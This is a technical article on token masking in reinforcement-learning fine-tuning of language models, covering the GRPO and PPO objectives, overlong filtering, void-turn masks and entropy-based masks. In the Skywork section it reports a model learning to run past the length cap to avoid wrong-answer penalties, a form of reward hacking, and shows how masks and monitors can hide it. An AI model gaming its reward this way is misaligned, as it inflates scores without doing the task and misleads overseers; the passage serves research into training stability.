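# Adaptive token masking to stabilise reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

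## How masking a token changes a policy-gradient update

In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, and a grader gives each response a number called the reward, often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights to make responses with high rewards more likely. Much of the research uses mathematics problems because a program can check the answers.

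Researchers call a response sampled during training a rollout. A rollout may contain tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and each token adds its own term to the update. A few of those terms can wreck a run that had been improving for days. One remedy is a token mask, which multiplies each token's term in the loss by 0 or 1. A 0 removes the token's gradient but leaves the token in the context, so later tokens still depend on it. Many rules for choosing which tokens to mask have appeared since early 2025. Whether a rule repairs training or hides a fault depends largely on how masking changes the average update.

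### The policy gradient

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model, or "policy", gives to that response. Training tries to raise the expected reward:

$$J=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$$

Only $\pi$ depends on the weights. Because $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, one can replace $\nabla\pi$ with $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, and the gradient becomes an average over responses that the model itself samples:

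$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

A language model generates one token at a time, so the probability of a response is a product of token probabilities and its logarithm is a sum. With $s_t$ for the gradient of the log-probability of token $t$, given everything before it,

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_t s_t\Big]$$

This is the policy gradient. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the longer derivation. The vector $s_t$ is the token's score, and moving the parameters in its direction makes the token more likely. The same reward multiplies every score in the response, so an incorrect step in a correct solution receives the same reward as the step that solved the problem.

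Scores have one property that matters a great deal here. At any position, their average over the vocabulary, weighted by the model's own probabilities, is zero:

$$\sum_v \pi(v)\,\nabla\log\pi(v)=\sum_v\nabla\pi(v)=\nabla 1=0$$

A trainer can therefore subtract a constant, called the baseline, from the reward without changing the average update. A good baseline makes the gradient estimate much less noisy.

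### The GRPO objective

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm to which researchers have attached most of these masks, takes its baseline from the other responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it. For a group of $G$ responses, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

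where $\bar R$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Every token of the response receives this same value. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage rises to 2.65. The division by the standard deviation thus gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves, which Lambert describes as a bias, though one that may help on the hardest problems.

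GRPO then maximises

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $r_{i,t}$ is the update ratio, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy before the update. The function "clip" replaces a value outside the interval with the nearest bound. The original objective also penalises drift from a reference model, but many later training runs leave this penalty out.

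### Importance sampling, and why the ratio is there

Generating rollouts is slow, so trainers usually take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step, the batch no longer comes from the current policy, and the derivation above fails. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each sample by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. If the current policy gives a token probability 0.1 and the sampling policy gave it 0.02, the token gets a weight of 5.

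The exact weight for a response is the product of its token ratios, so small differences in the ratios compound over a long response. Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, the documentation of an open-source training library, gives an example where every token has a ratio of 1.1. The product is about 2.6 after 10 tokens and about 13,780 after 100. A few rollouts can then dominate a batch, which gives the estimate very high variance even though it is correct on average.

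GRPO and most of its relatives weight each token by its own ratio instead. This keeps the variance manageable but introduces a bias, because the weight corrects for how likely the current policy is to choose the token, but not for how likely it is to reach the text before it. Han and Hu (2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that the token-level estimate is unbiased for a substitute objective, in which the prefixes still come from the sampling policy. Zheng, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, call this substitute a first-order approximation to the true objective. The gradients of the two objectives agree when the policies are identical and diverge as the policies do.

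Zheng and colleagues also split the token's weight into two factors, the update ratio and the mismatch ratio. The mismatch ratio differs from 1 because the software that samples text and the software that computes gradients produce slightly different token probabilities, even with identical model parameters. A mask can act on either factor or on their product, and papers do not always make clear which.

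### Clipping is already a mask

The clip in the GRPO objective comes from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and it approximates a trust region, a limit on how far the policy may move from the one that produced the data. It looks like a limit on the size of a weight. In its effect on the gradient it is a mask. With the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, a token whose ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.2 always has a live gradient. Outside that interval there are four cases:

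| Advantage | Update ratio | What the minimum selects | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.3 | $1.2A$, a constant | Zero |
| Positive | 0.7 | $0.7A$ | Live: raises the token's probability |
| Negative | 1.3 | $1.3A$ | Live: lowers the token's probability |
| Negative | 0.7 | $0.8A$, a constant | Zero |

The gradient of a constant is zero, so two of the four tokens drop out. Their probabilities have already moved past the bound in the direction the advantage favours. A token that has moved the wrong way keeps its gradient, so the update can bring it back. Zheng and colleagues write this rule as a factor $M_t$, which is 0 for the two tokens that drop out and 1 otherwise, so a token's contribution is $M_t\,r_t\,A\,s_t$.

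On the first gradient step after sampling, every update ratio equals 1, so the mask removes nothing. It can remove tokens only on later steps that reuse the same batch. Masking a token doesn't keep its ratio inside the clipping interval, because all tokens share the same weights and the gradients of other tokens can push the ratio further out. When the advantage is negative and the ratio is high, the size of the token's term has no upper limit, so at a ratio of 20 it is 20 times its size at a ratio of 1. Some implementations therefore add a second bound for this case, typically at a ratio of 3.

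The interval's effect also depends heavily on a token's initial probability. A token that starts at 0.01 reaches the upper bound when its probability rises to 0.012, while one that starts at 0.9 can never reach it because its ratio cannot exceed 1.11. Lambert notes that when a key reasoning step starts out improbable, clipping can keep removing its gradient just as the model begins to learn it.

### Four choices that describe any mask

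PPO's mask removes single tokens, while other masks remove a whole response or everything after some point in it. A mask may be based on one of the ratios, the token's probability, or the entropy of the next-token distribution (its spread, which is near zero when one token is almost certain). Some masks apply only when the advantage is positive, or only when it is negative. When a token falls outside the bounds, a rule can set its weight to zero or cap it (truncation).

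Let $w$ be a token's importance weight. Capping at 5 replaces $w$ with $\min(w,5)$, so a token with weight 6 is given weight 5. A mask with the same bound gives that token weight 0, so a token at 5.01 is ignored even though one at 4.99 keeps its full weight.

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, sort the better-known methods on a grid of this kind, which Lambert reproduces. The table below takes five rules from it and adds a suffix mask that Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) tested in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*

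| Rule | Acts on | Measures | Depends on sign? | Outside the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO clipping | Token | Ratio, 0.8 to 1.2 | Yes | Zero |
| Truncated importance sampling | Token | Ratio, at most 2 | No | Cap |
| IcePop | Token | Ratio, 0.5 to 5 | No | Zero |
| GSPO | Response | Geometric mean of token ratios, 0.9997 to 1.0004 | Yes | Zero |
| TOPR | Response | Product of token ratios, at most 1 | Negative only | Cap |
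| Suffix mask | Everything after a trigger token | Ratio of the trigger, below 0.0001 | Negative only | Zero |

GSPO's interval is much narrower than PPO's because it bounds an average over the whole response, where deviations of individual tokens largely cancel.

### Why a mask is not neutral

Masking tokens can make the update smaller and perhaps slow learning, but most masks in use also change the update's average direction.

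Consider one position in an on-policy rollout, and suppose that whatever token comes next, the advantage is the same number $A$. There is nothing to learn here, and the expected update is indeed $A$ times the mean score, which is zero. Now add a mask $m(v)$ that depends on which token $v$ the model happened to sample. The expected update becomes

$$A\sum_v m(v)\,\pi(v)\,\nabla\log\pi(v)=A\sum_{v\ \text{kept}}\nabla\pi(v)=A\,\nabla P_{\text{kept}}$$

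where $P_{\text{kept}}$ is the total probability of the tokens that the mask keeps. With a positive advantage, the update therefore moves probability onto the tokens that escape the mask. With a negative one it moves probability onto the tokens that the mask removes. Neither movement has anything to do with which token leads to a better answer.

Suppose there are only two tokens, a common one with probability 0.9 and a rare one with probability 0.1. The score for the common token's logit, the raw number that the model turns into a probability, is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 when the model samples the common token and −0.9 when it samples the rare one. The mean score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0. Masking the rare token removes the second product, so the mean becomes 0.09.

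If the advantage is +1, a single expected step of size 1 on the two logits raises the common token's probability from 0.900 to 0.915 and lowers the entropy from 0.325 to 0.291 nats. Over many such updates, the distribution sharpens even if the reward doesn't favour the common token. If the advantage is −1, the same mask lowers the common token's probability to 0.883 and raises the rare token's, even though the model never learns from the rare token directly.

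GRPO's advantages average to zero over a group, which might seem to settle the matter. It does not, because the average that counts is the one at a given prefix. Marek and Ryabinin point out that a prefix which usually leads to a correct answer has a positive expected advantage, and a prefix that already contains a mistake has a negative one. In the two-token case, an expected advantage of +0.5 leaves an offset of 0.045 on the common logit and an expected advantage of −0.5 leaves −0.045. Han and Hu derive the general form of the leftover term: the covariance, over responses, between the reward and the summed mean scores of the masked or capped tokens. For a mask or cap on whole responses the mean score is a single constant per prompt, and subtracting the group's mean reward cancels it. The result can still differ from the true gradient, since the mask has changed which responses count, but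 a constant shift in the reward no longer matters. (Subtracting the mean score at each token, a correction known as score centering, does the equivalent job at token level.)

A mask that depends on the sign of the advantage adds another offset. Suppose the advantage at this position is pure noise, +1 or −1 with equal chance whichever token the model picks. If the mask removes the rare token in both cases, the two offsets cancel on average. If it removes the rare token only when the advantage is positive, an average offset of 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045 remains, and the common token gains from noise alone. If it removes the rare token only when the advantage is negative, the rare token gains.

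Some masks keep the mean score at zero. A mask that depends only on the preceding text does so because it keeps or drops all the candidate tokens at a position together. One example is a rule that skips every position where the entropy is below a fixed value. The drawback is that the model misses whatever it could have learned at the skipped positions. A random mask is safer still. *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) keeps each token with probability $p$ and divides its term by $p$, which reproduces the full GRPO gradient on average but multiplies the average squared size of each term by $1/p$. The method is meant to save computation and cannot single out harmful tokens.

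*MRC-MMAgent* (2026), which studies agents that play several roles in one rollout, states what a mask would need in order to be harmless. Leaving normalisation aside, the bias is approximately

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[A\sum_{t\ \text{masked}} s_t\Big]$$

and it vanishes only if the scores of the removed tokens are uncorrelated with the advantage. Nobody would expect that of tokens that a rule has selected for being unusual.

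The bias from a mask is therefore justified only if the mask reduces variance enough to compensate, and it can reduce variance a great deal. Suppose the batch is stale, so that the sampling policy gave the two tokens probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, while the current policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The importance weight of the rare token is then 5. With a constant advantage of 1, four treatments affect the common token's logit as follows.

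| Treatment | Weight of the rare token | Mean (should be 0) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full importance sampling | 5 | 0 | 0.413 |
| Cap at 2 | 2 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| No correction | 1 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Mask above 2 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.0002 |

The mask almost eliminates the noise but has the largest bias of the four, larger even than applying no correction. Because bias, unlike noise, does not average out over many updates, a mask that stabilises the first few hundred steps may still push the policy steadily in one direction. The example has no reward signal. In a real run, the bias competes with a genuine gradient, and the size of the bias depends on how much probability the mask removes and how far the advantage at each prefix is from zero.

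### What the loss divides by

Because the loss is an average, masking tokens requires a choice of what to average over. Methods differ on this even without masks. GRPO divides each response's summed loss by that response's length, some methods pool all tokens in the batch, and others divide by a fixed maximum length. In an example by Lambert with one response of four tokens and one of seven, GRPO gives each token a gradient of 0.25 in the short response and 0.14 in the long one. Pooling gives every token 0.18.

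Suppose a mask removes 200 tokens from a 1,000-token response. Dividing the summed loss by all 1,000 tokens leaves each remaining token with a weight of 1/1,000 and reduces the response's total weight by 20%. Dividing by the 800 remaining tokens raises each one's weight to 1/800 and restores the total. The second method seems fairer when the mask removes few tokens, but if only 10 remain, each has 100 times its original weight, so a mask meant to limit large updates can cause them.

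Whether masked tokens count in the loss's denominator often depends on where the programmer put the mask. Training code keeps an array of zeros and ones, the response mask, that marks which tokens to train on. In the verl library, according to Li, rejecting a token changes this array. A loss that divides by the array's sum, as Lambert's sample code does, will then count only the kept tokens. PPO clipping doesn't change the array, so clipped tokens stay in the denominator with a gradient of zero. Two experiments with the same threshold may therefore differ in step size, which may explain some of the difference that a paper attributes to its masking rule.

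Zheng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model (one that sends each token through a few of many sub-networks) on 4,096 mathematics problems, and compared a plain sum over tokens with GRPO's division by response length. Both runs were stable, but the one that divided by length reached lower accuracy.

### Recognising a collapse

Collapse means a lasting fall in reward or held-out accuracy during training, often with gradient spikes or a sharp change in entropy or response length. A temporary dip or a plateau does not count. Zheng and colleagues set a stricter standard for stable training, which requires rewards and benchmark scores to improve steadily and internal measures such as entropy to change smoothly.

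In their experiments with one update per batch, removing the mismatch ratio from the loss made training collapse quickly, with a sharp drop in entropy. With two or four updates per batch, runs without clipping collapsed early, so PPO's mask was necessary there even though it is biased.

Training reward is the easiest signal to obtain and the easiest to misread, because it covers only the training prompts and the grader's criteria for success. Held-out accuracy is more trustworthy but noisy, so Zheng and colleagues averaged 32 responses to each of 90 competition problems. Entropy near zero means that the model's samples barely vary, while a sudden rise suggests that its output is becoming too random. The gradient norm, the overall length of the update vector, shows spikes as they happen. It also shrinks whenever a mask removes more terms, so a smooth curve is weak evidence that training is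 stable. Response length can jump or shrink before accuracy changes.

More direct measures compare the policy that sampled the data with the policy in training. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(q/p)$, where $q$ is the sampling probability and $p$ the training probability. Single terms of that average can be negative and hide one another, so many trainers prefer an estimate known as K3,

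$$\rho-\log\rho-1,\qquad \rho=p/q$$

which is never negative and has the same mean. For the stale batch above, the simple estimate is 0.085 when the common token appears and −1.61 when the rare one does; K3 gives 0.004 and 2.39. Both average 0.051. But if the trainer masks the rare token and then averages K3 over the kept tokens alone, the monitor reads 0.004. The policies are as far apart as before, and over nine tenths of the measured divergence has gone. A monitor of this kind has to include the masked tokens.

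A large share of masked tokens can be a sign of lost learning, but a small share doesn't show that a run is stable. Tian and colleagues took 1,024 updates on each batch of rollouts with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model. Under the standard clipping bounds of 0.8 and 1.2, the clipped share kept growing and accuracy levelled off early. With bounds of 0 and 5, the share stayed low and the model learned quickly, but the run collapsed midway. The average ratio of current to sampling probability on tokens with a negative advantage was a better warning sign. It dropped sharply in the runs that collapsed and stayed close to 1 in those that did not.

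## From early 2025: masks set by fixed rules

A program can apply the first masks of this period without measuring the policy. It checks where a token came from, whether a response reached its end, or whether a turn produced anything usable.

### Text the model did not write

When a language model uses a search engine or runs code, its rollout mixes text from two sources. The model writes the reasoning and the queries, and the surrounding software pastes in the results. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models to answer questions in this way. One of their examples asks for the birthplace of the singer behind a perfume called Curious. Leaving out some reasoning and a third search, the rollout and its mask look like this:

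| Segment | Source | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: find out who the singer is | Model | 1 |
| Query about the perfume | Model | 1 |
| Passage naming Britney Spears | Search engine | 0 |
| Query about her birthplace | Model | 1 |
| Passage naming McComb, Mississippi | Search engine | 0 |
| Answer: McComb, Mississippi | Model | 1 |

Jin and colleagues also leave the passages out of the KL penalty and divide the loss by the number of tokens the model wrote.

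This mask introduces no bias. The probability of the rollout is a product of the model's token probabilities and the search engine's, and only the model's depend on the weights. The true policy gradient therefore has no terms for the passages, and the mistake would be to keep them. If the search engine draws a token from some distribution $q$, the average score at that position is

$$\sum_v q(v)\,\nabla\log\pi(v)$$

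which is generally not zero when $q$ differs from $\pi$, so a baseline cannot cancel it. Without the mask, a model learns to reproduce encyclopaedia text in successful rollouts and to avoid it in failed ones.

Jin and colleagues compared training with and without the mask on seven question-answering benchmarks, using PPO. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of exactly correct answers averaged 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it, and the masked model scored higher on all seven. With the 3-billion-parameter version, the averages were 0.303 and 0.262, though the unmasked model scored slightly higher on two of the harder benchmarks. Even with the mask, reward collapsed after many steps in GRPO runs, while PPO runs stayed stable.

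*R1-Searcher* (2025), from the same month, applies the same mask. *R-Search* (2025) masks the retrieved documents but trains on the evidence that the model extracts from them, because the model generated that text.

The practice is now routine, and the remaining risk is a programming error. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, advises building the mask segment by segment as the rollout grows, then checking that it is as long as the token list, contains only zeros and ones, and has at least one 1. An error would be easy to make in Search-R1, where the software inserts a first-person sentence admitting the mistake when the model produces neither a query nor an answer. The sentence reads like the model's own reasoning, but by Verma's rule it should get a 0.

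### Responses cut off at the length limit

Trainers cap the length of a response to save computation. A response that hits the cap usually has no final answer, so the grader scores it as wrong, and every token in it receives a negative advantage even if the reasoning was sound.

Suppose two of eight responses finish with a correct answer, two finish with a wrong one and four hit the length cap. Those four each get an advantage of −0.58. If two of them would have reached the correct answer with more room, their advantage should have been +1, so the update lowers their probability when it should raise it. A zero reward is therefore noisy, because it depends partly on where the trainer set the cap.

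Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *DAPO*, a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, by masking every token of a truncated response. They call this overlong filtering. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with a cap of 20,480 tokens and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of American competition problems. Plain GRPO scored 30%, and adding filtering raised this to 36%. Four further changes, added one at a time, brought the score to 50%. Models have long since passed these scores, so only the differences still matter. The six-point gain comes from filtering alone, but Yu and colleagues measured it on plain GRPO, so it doesn't show how much filtering adds to the full recipe.

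A later change added a length penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to −1 at the cap, so a correct response of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 instead of 1. According to *Recipe*, the June 2025 guide to running DAPO in the verl training library, most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, ran without filtering because it overlapped with this penalty. verl therefore doesn't implement filtering.

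In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the blogger kalomaze argues that the penalty and the mask do not overlap, because the penalty gives the model a reason to write less, whereas a mask is "the absence of pressure".

### When an overlong answer costs nothing

He, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Skywork AI tested this directly in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*. They limited responses to about 8,000 tokens and started from a 7-billion-parameter model that already wrote long chains of reasoning. At the start of a closely related run, about 40% of responses hit that limit.

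Let $p$ be the share of responses to a prompt that finish, and $a$ the accuracy of those that do. Since a truncated response scores 0, He and colleagues write the expected reward as $J=p\,a$. Training can raise it by finishing more often or by answering better:

$$\nabla J=a\,\nabla p+p\,\nabla a$$

They hoped that a mask would make the model concentrate on the second term. What it does depends on the baseline. Removing the truncated responses doesn't touch the reward part of the gradient, because their reward was 0 anyway. But the baseline $b$ no longer averages out, and it leaves a term $-b\,\nabla p$. Apart from the division by the standard deviation, the expected update becomes

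$$(a-b)\,\nabla p+p\,\nabla a$$

If the baseline is the mean reward of all responses, $b=pa$ and the push towards finishing shrinks to $(1-p)\,a\,\nabla p$. If it is the mean over finished responses only, $b=a$ and the push disappears. He and colleagues tried both versions. In the group of eight above, the advantages are:

| Treatment | Correct (2) | Wrong (2) | Cut off (4) | Push towards finishing |
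|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | $a\,\nabla p$ |
| Mask, baseline from all responses | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 | $(1-p)\,a\,\nabla p$ |
| Mask, baseline from finished responses | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | None |

The reported curves follow this order. Without a mask, the truncation rate fell and overall training accuracy rose, although accuracy among finished responses dropped sharply at first. With the baseline taken from finished responses, the truncation rate rose steadily and overall accuracy declined, while accuracy among finished responses kept improving. The other mask fell in between. (DAPO, as kalomaze describes it, also computes advantages before masking.)

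The truncation rate rose, whereas a missing push would explain only a flat rate. The last row of the table suggests why. A wrong answer scores −1 and being cut off at the cap carries no penalty, so a model that is likely to be wrong does better by continuing. If 60 of 100 responses finish and 30 are correct, accuracy among the finished responses is 50%. If ten of the wrong ones run past the cap instead, accuracy rises to 60% with the same number of correct answers. He and colleagues call the pattern a form of reward hacking, meaning that the model raises its score without doing the task better.

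This is the first way a mask can hide a problem. The run would have looked healthy to anyone who monitored only the responses that remain in the loss.

He and colleagues then tested the models with a limit of 32,000 tokens, where truncation is rare. All three treatments gave the same accuracy on AIME 2024, so the masks had not improved reasoning. The final recipe uses no mask, and unmasked training had the benefit of shortening responses. In the full run, a first stage at the short cap cut the average response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 at comparable accuracy. When a later stage raised the cap, length and accuracy both grew again, which suggests that the noisy penalty did no lasting harm.

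The results from Yu and colleagues and from Skywork can both be right. Yu and colleagues trained a base model, which usually writes much shorter responses at first, under a far higher cap, so their filter probably removed a smaller share of each batch. Other experiments mostly support the concern about length:

- *VL Norm* (2025) tested the rest of the DAPO recipe with filtering, with the length penalty and with neither, on an arithmetic puzzle. Filtering produced the longest responses and did not help accuracy. The penalty produced the shortest, and did not help either.
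- *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) varied the share of truncated responses that the mask removed while training coding models. More masking made responses grow faster towards the cap. Masking all of them brought a quick rise in performance and then a decline.
- In *PAEC* (2026), where truncated responses could not reliably earn a positive reward, about a tenth hit the cap at the start and the share fell during training.

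However, Hugging Face's Open-R1 project, which kalomaze quotes, found overlong filtering essential to stability. The project later reported that training rewards went up while held-out results got worse. Kalomaze suspects that the mask caused this, but concedes that there are too many other possible causes to be sure.

Masking can also remove too much of the training signal. Verma turned on a commonly recommended setting that masks truncated responses, and learning stalled with no visible sign in the loss. Most responses needed to be long and hit the length cap, so the mask left few in each group. When the remaining responses all have the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Verma raised the cap in response, and advises using such a mask only when truncation is unusual and monitoring the share of the batch it removes.

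Two later designs try to keep the useful part of the penalty. The conditional mask in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* exempts a truncated response from the penalty only if it has not given an incorrect answer and does not repeat itself, among other conditions. It therefore still penalises rambling, and the runs were more stable and ended with higher performance than with full masking or no masking. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) puts several problems into one response, so that the grader can score whatever the model completed before the length cap. In its example with three problems, four truncated responses contain 0, 1, 2 and 1 correct answers. This gives them advantages of −1/3, 0, +1/3 and 0, which overlong filtering would discard.

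### Turns that lead nowhere

Masking tool output corrects the gradient, but the output stays in the context and can still destabilise training. In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve mathematics problems over several turns by writing Python code and reading the result. Single-turn training was smooth, but multi-turn training produced gradient spikes and collapsed even though the tool output was masked.

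They trace the problem to text unlike anything the model saw in pretraining, such as an odd error message or a block of numbers. After reading such text, the model becomes less predictable and samples tokens to which it gives very low probability. Those tokens then become part of the context, which makes the drift worse. In one rollout, the first turn looked normal, the second and third contained improbable passages, and the fourth was nonsense.

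Improbable tokens also have large gradients. For a sampled token $c$, the size of the gradient on the logits contains the factor

$$\sqrt{1-2P(c)+\sum_j P(j)^2}$$

If the two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, this is 0.014 when the model samples the common one and 1.40, about 100 times as large, when it samples the rare one.

Xue and colleagues look for void turns rather than for such tokens directly. A void turn contains neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. Typical cases are half-written code, repetition and a response that stops too early. If any turn is void, they mask the whole trajectory. A turn whose code crashes is not void, so the model can still learn to recover from errors.

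Their ablation compares this rule with four alternatives. The scores are percentages, and each is the best reached within 1,000 gradient steps, which makes the unstable runs look better than they are.

| Treatment | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask trajectories with a void turn | 50.5 | 88.4 |
| Stop generating at a void turn, no mask | 26.1 | 77.3 |
| Mask tokens with the highest update ratios | 26.3 | 75.0 |
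| Mask tokens with the lowest probabilities | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| None of these | 20.8 | 73.1 |

Stopping at a void turn prevents the nonsense that would follow but recovers only a small part of the gain, so most of the benefit comes from keeping these trajectories out of the loss. Xue and colleagues' explanation is that a trajectory with a void turn almost never succeeds, so its sound early turns receive the same negative advantage as the broken one, and the model reverts to single-turn answers. However, the mask removes both this unfair penalty and the large gradients, and the ablation cannot separate the two effects. The two token-level masks may also have performed badly because their thresholds, as Xue and colleagues acknowledge, are hard to tune.

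*Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a gain of similar size from a related filter. Removing trajectories that had failed tool calls or offered no useful contrast raised the same base model's score on AIME 2024 from 10.6% to 29.2%.

The objection to overlong filtering applies here too. If void trajectories always fail and the baseline is computed only from the remaining ones, the loss does not directly discourage void turns, and the unfamiliar tool output that provokes them remains. Xue and colleagues do report fewer improbable tokens and a steadier gradient norm under their rule. The drop in improbable tokens is better evidence that the model itself improved, since any mask on large terms steadies the gradient norm. The most useful measure for anyone using the rule is the share of void turns among all rollouts, including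 the masked ones.

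## From May 2025: choosing tokens by entropy and probability

The rule about void turns doesn't use the model's own probabilities, and the two token-level masks that did use them performed far worse. From May 2025 several groups worked out which tokens change a model most, and in which direction. They relied on two quantities that are easy to confuse: the probability of the sampled token, and the entropy of the whole distribution at that position. Entropy is low where the model is confident, but the model will still occasionally sample an improbable token there.

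### Why improbable tokens dominate the update

Xue and colleagues' formula for the size of a token's gradient follows from the softmax function, which turns the logits $z_v$ into probabilities, $\pi(v)=e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$. For a sampled token $c$, therefore, $\log\pi(c)=z_c-\log\sum_u e^{z_u}$, and differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial\log\pi(c)}{\partial z_v}=\mathbf 1[v=c]-\pi(v)$$

The gradient's component for the sampled token's logit is $1-\pi(c)$, and its components for the other logits sum to $-(1-\pi(c))$. The gradient is shortest when those other components are equal and longest when one of them accounts for the whole sum. With $N$ tokens in the vocabulary, its length therefore lies between $\sqrt{N/(N-1)}\,(1-\pi(c))$ and $\sqrt2\,(1-\pi(c))$. The length is 0.10 to 0.14 for a token sampled at probability 0.9, and nine times as large, 0.90 to 1.27, for one sampled at probability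 0.1.

In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) extended these bounds to every layer of the network, assuming that each layer stretches or shrinks a gradient only within fixed limits. They tested the effect on a 7-billion-parameter model learning logic puzzles about who is lying. Updating only the tokens with probabilities below 0.25 shifted the confident tokens (those above 0.75) more than updating the confident tokens themselves did. In a normal update, slightly under half of the confident tokens with a positive advantage became more likely, although all of them should have.

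Their first remedy, Advantage Reweighting, shrinks the advantage of improbable tokens:

$$A'_{i,t}=\big[\alpha\,\pi(y_{i,t})+(1-\alpha)\big]A_i$$

With $\alpha=0.3$, a token with a probability near 0 keeps 70% of its advantage, and one with a probability near 1 keeps all of it. This is a mild correction, which reduces the gradient of a token at 0.01 from about 10 times that of a token at 0.9 to about 7 times.

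The second remedy, Lopti, applies two masks in turn, so that the trainer updates first on tokens with probabilities up to 0.5 and then on the rest. If the first update makes a high-probability token in a good response less likely, that token's gradient grows, and the second update can correct the error. With the order reversed, the model did worse than under plain GRPO, and training collapsed after the fourth epoch.

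On the puzzles, a 3-billion-parameter model improved on GRPO's result by 35.9% with reweighting, 38.5% with Lopti and 46.2% with both. On mathematics, the average gains were only 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. Plain GRPO did not collapse in these comparisons, so they show that the methods improve learning, but not that they prevent collapse. Reweighting needs tuning for each task: on the puzzles, values of $\alpha$ outside 0.2 to 0.3 could do worse than GRPO, while mathematics worked best at 0.1. Lopti needs extra computation because it updates twice.

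### Which updates use up entropy

You can't tell from the size of a gradient whether it makes the model more or less certain. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, studied this after training 11 base models from four families. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. Accuracy $R$ and entropy $H$ closely fit the curve $R=-a\,e^{H}+b$, which implies that accuracy can rise no higher than $b-a$, its value when entropy reaches zero. The close fit doesn't prove that low entropy causes the plateau, because two quantities that change fast and then level off will often trace a smooth curve together. Cui and colleagues note that other models and off-policy data show different patterns.

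The account of why entropy falls stands on firmer ground. The derivative of entropy with respect to a logit is $-\pi(v)(\log\pi(v)+H)$, and $-H$ is the mean of $\log\pi$. Multiplying by the change in each logit and summing gives, for small steps, minus the covariance between log-probability and logit change. If the advantages at a position average to zero, the expected policy-gradient step changes each logit by $\eta\,\pi(v)A(v)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. As *CE-GPPO* (2025) shows in full,

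$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(v),\ \pi(v)A(v)\big)$$

The earlier example had two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If the common one leads to a correct answer 70% of the time and the rare one 20%, the centred advantages are +0.05 and −0.45, and entropy falls by about $0.018\eta$. If the success rates are swapped, entropy rises by the same amount. Entropy therefore falls whenever the more probable token also earns the higher average reward, which Cui and colleagues found was usually the case throughout training.

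Their Clip-Cov mask gives every token in the batch a score,

$$c_i=\big(\log\pi_i-\overline{\log\pi}\big)\big(A_i-\bar A\big)$$

and sets the gradient to zero for a few tokens drawn at random from those whose scores lie in a chosen band. (A sister method, KL-Cov, keeps the highest-scoring tokens in the loss but adds a KL penalty to them.) Verma masked 2 tokens in 10,000, with a band from 1 to 5.

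At such settings, the mask mainly keeps rare tokens in failed responses from being pushed down further and hardly touches confident tokens in successful ones, contrary to what the usual description suggests. Because $\log\pi$ cannot exceed 0, a confident token's log-probability can exceed the batch average by at most the average entropy. If the average entropy is 0.3, a confident token with an advantage of 1.73 scores at most 0.52, too low to be masked, while a token of probability 0.01 in a wrong response with an advantage of −0.58 scores 2.5. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, a November 2025 paper, reports that these scores correlate only weakly with measured entropy changes and attributes most of the entropy loss to tokens with positive advantages.

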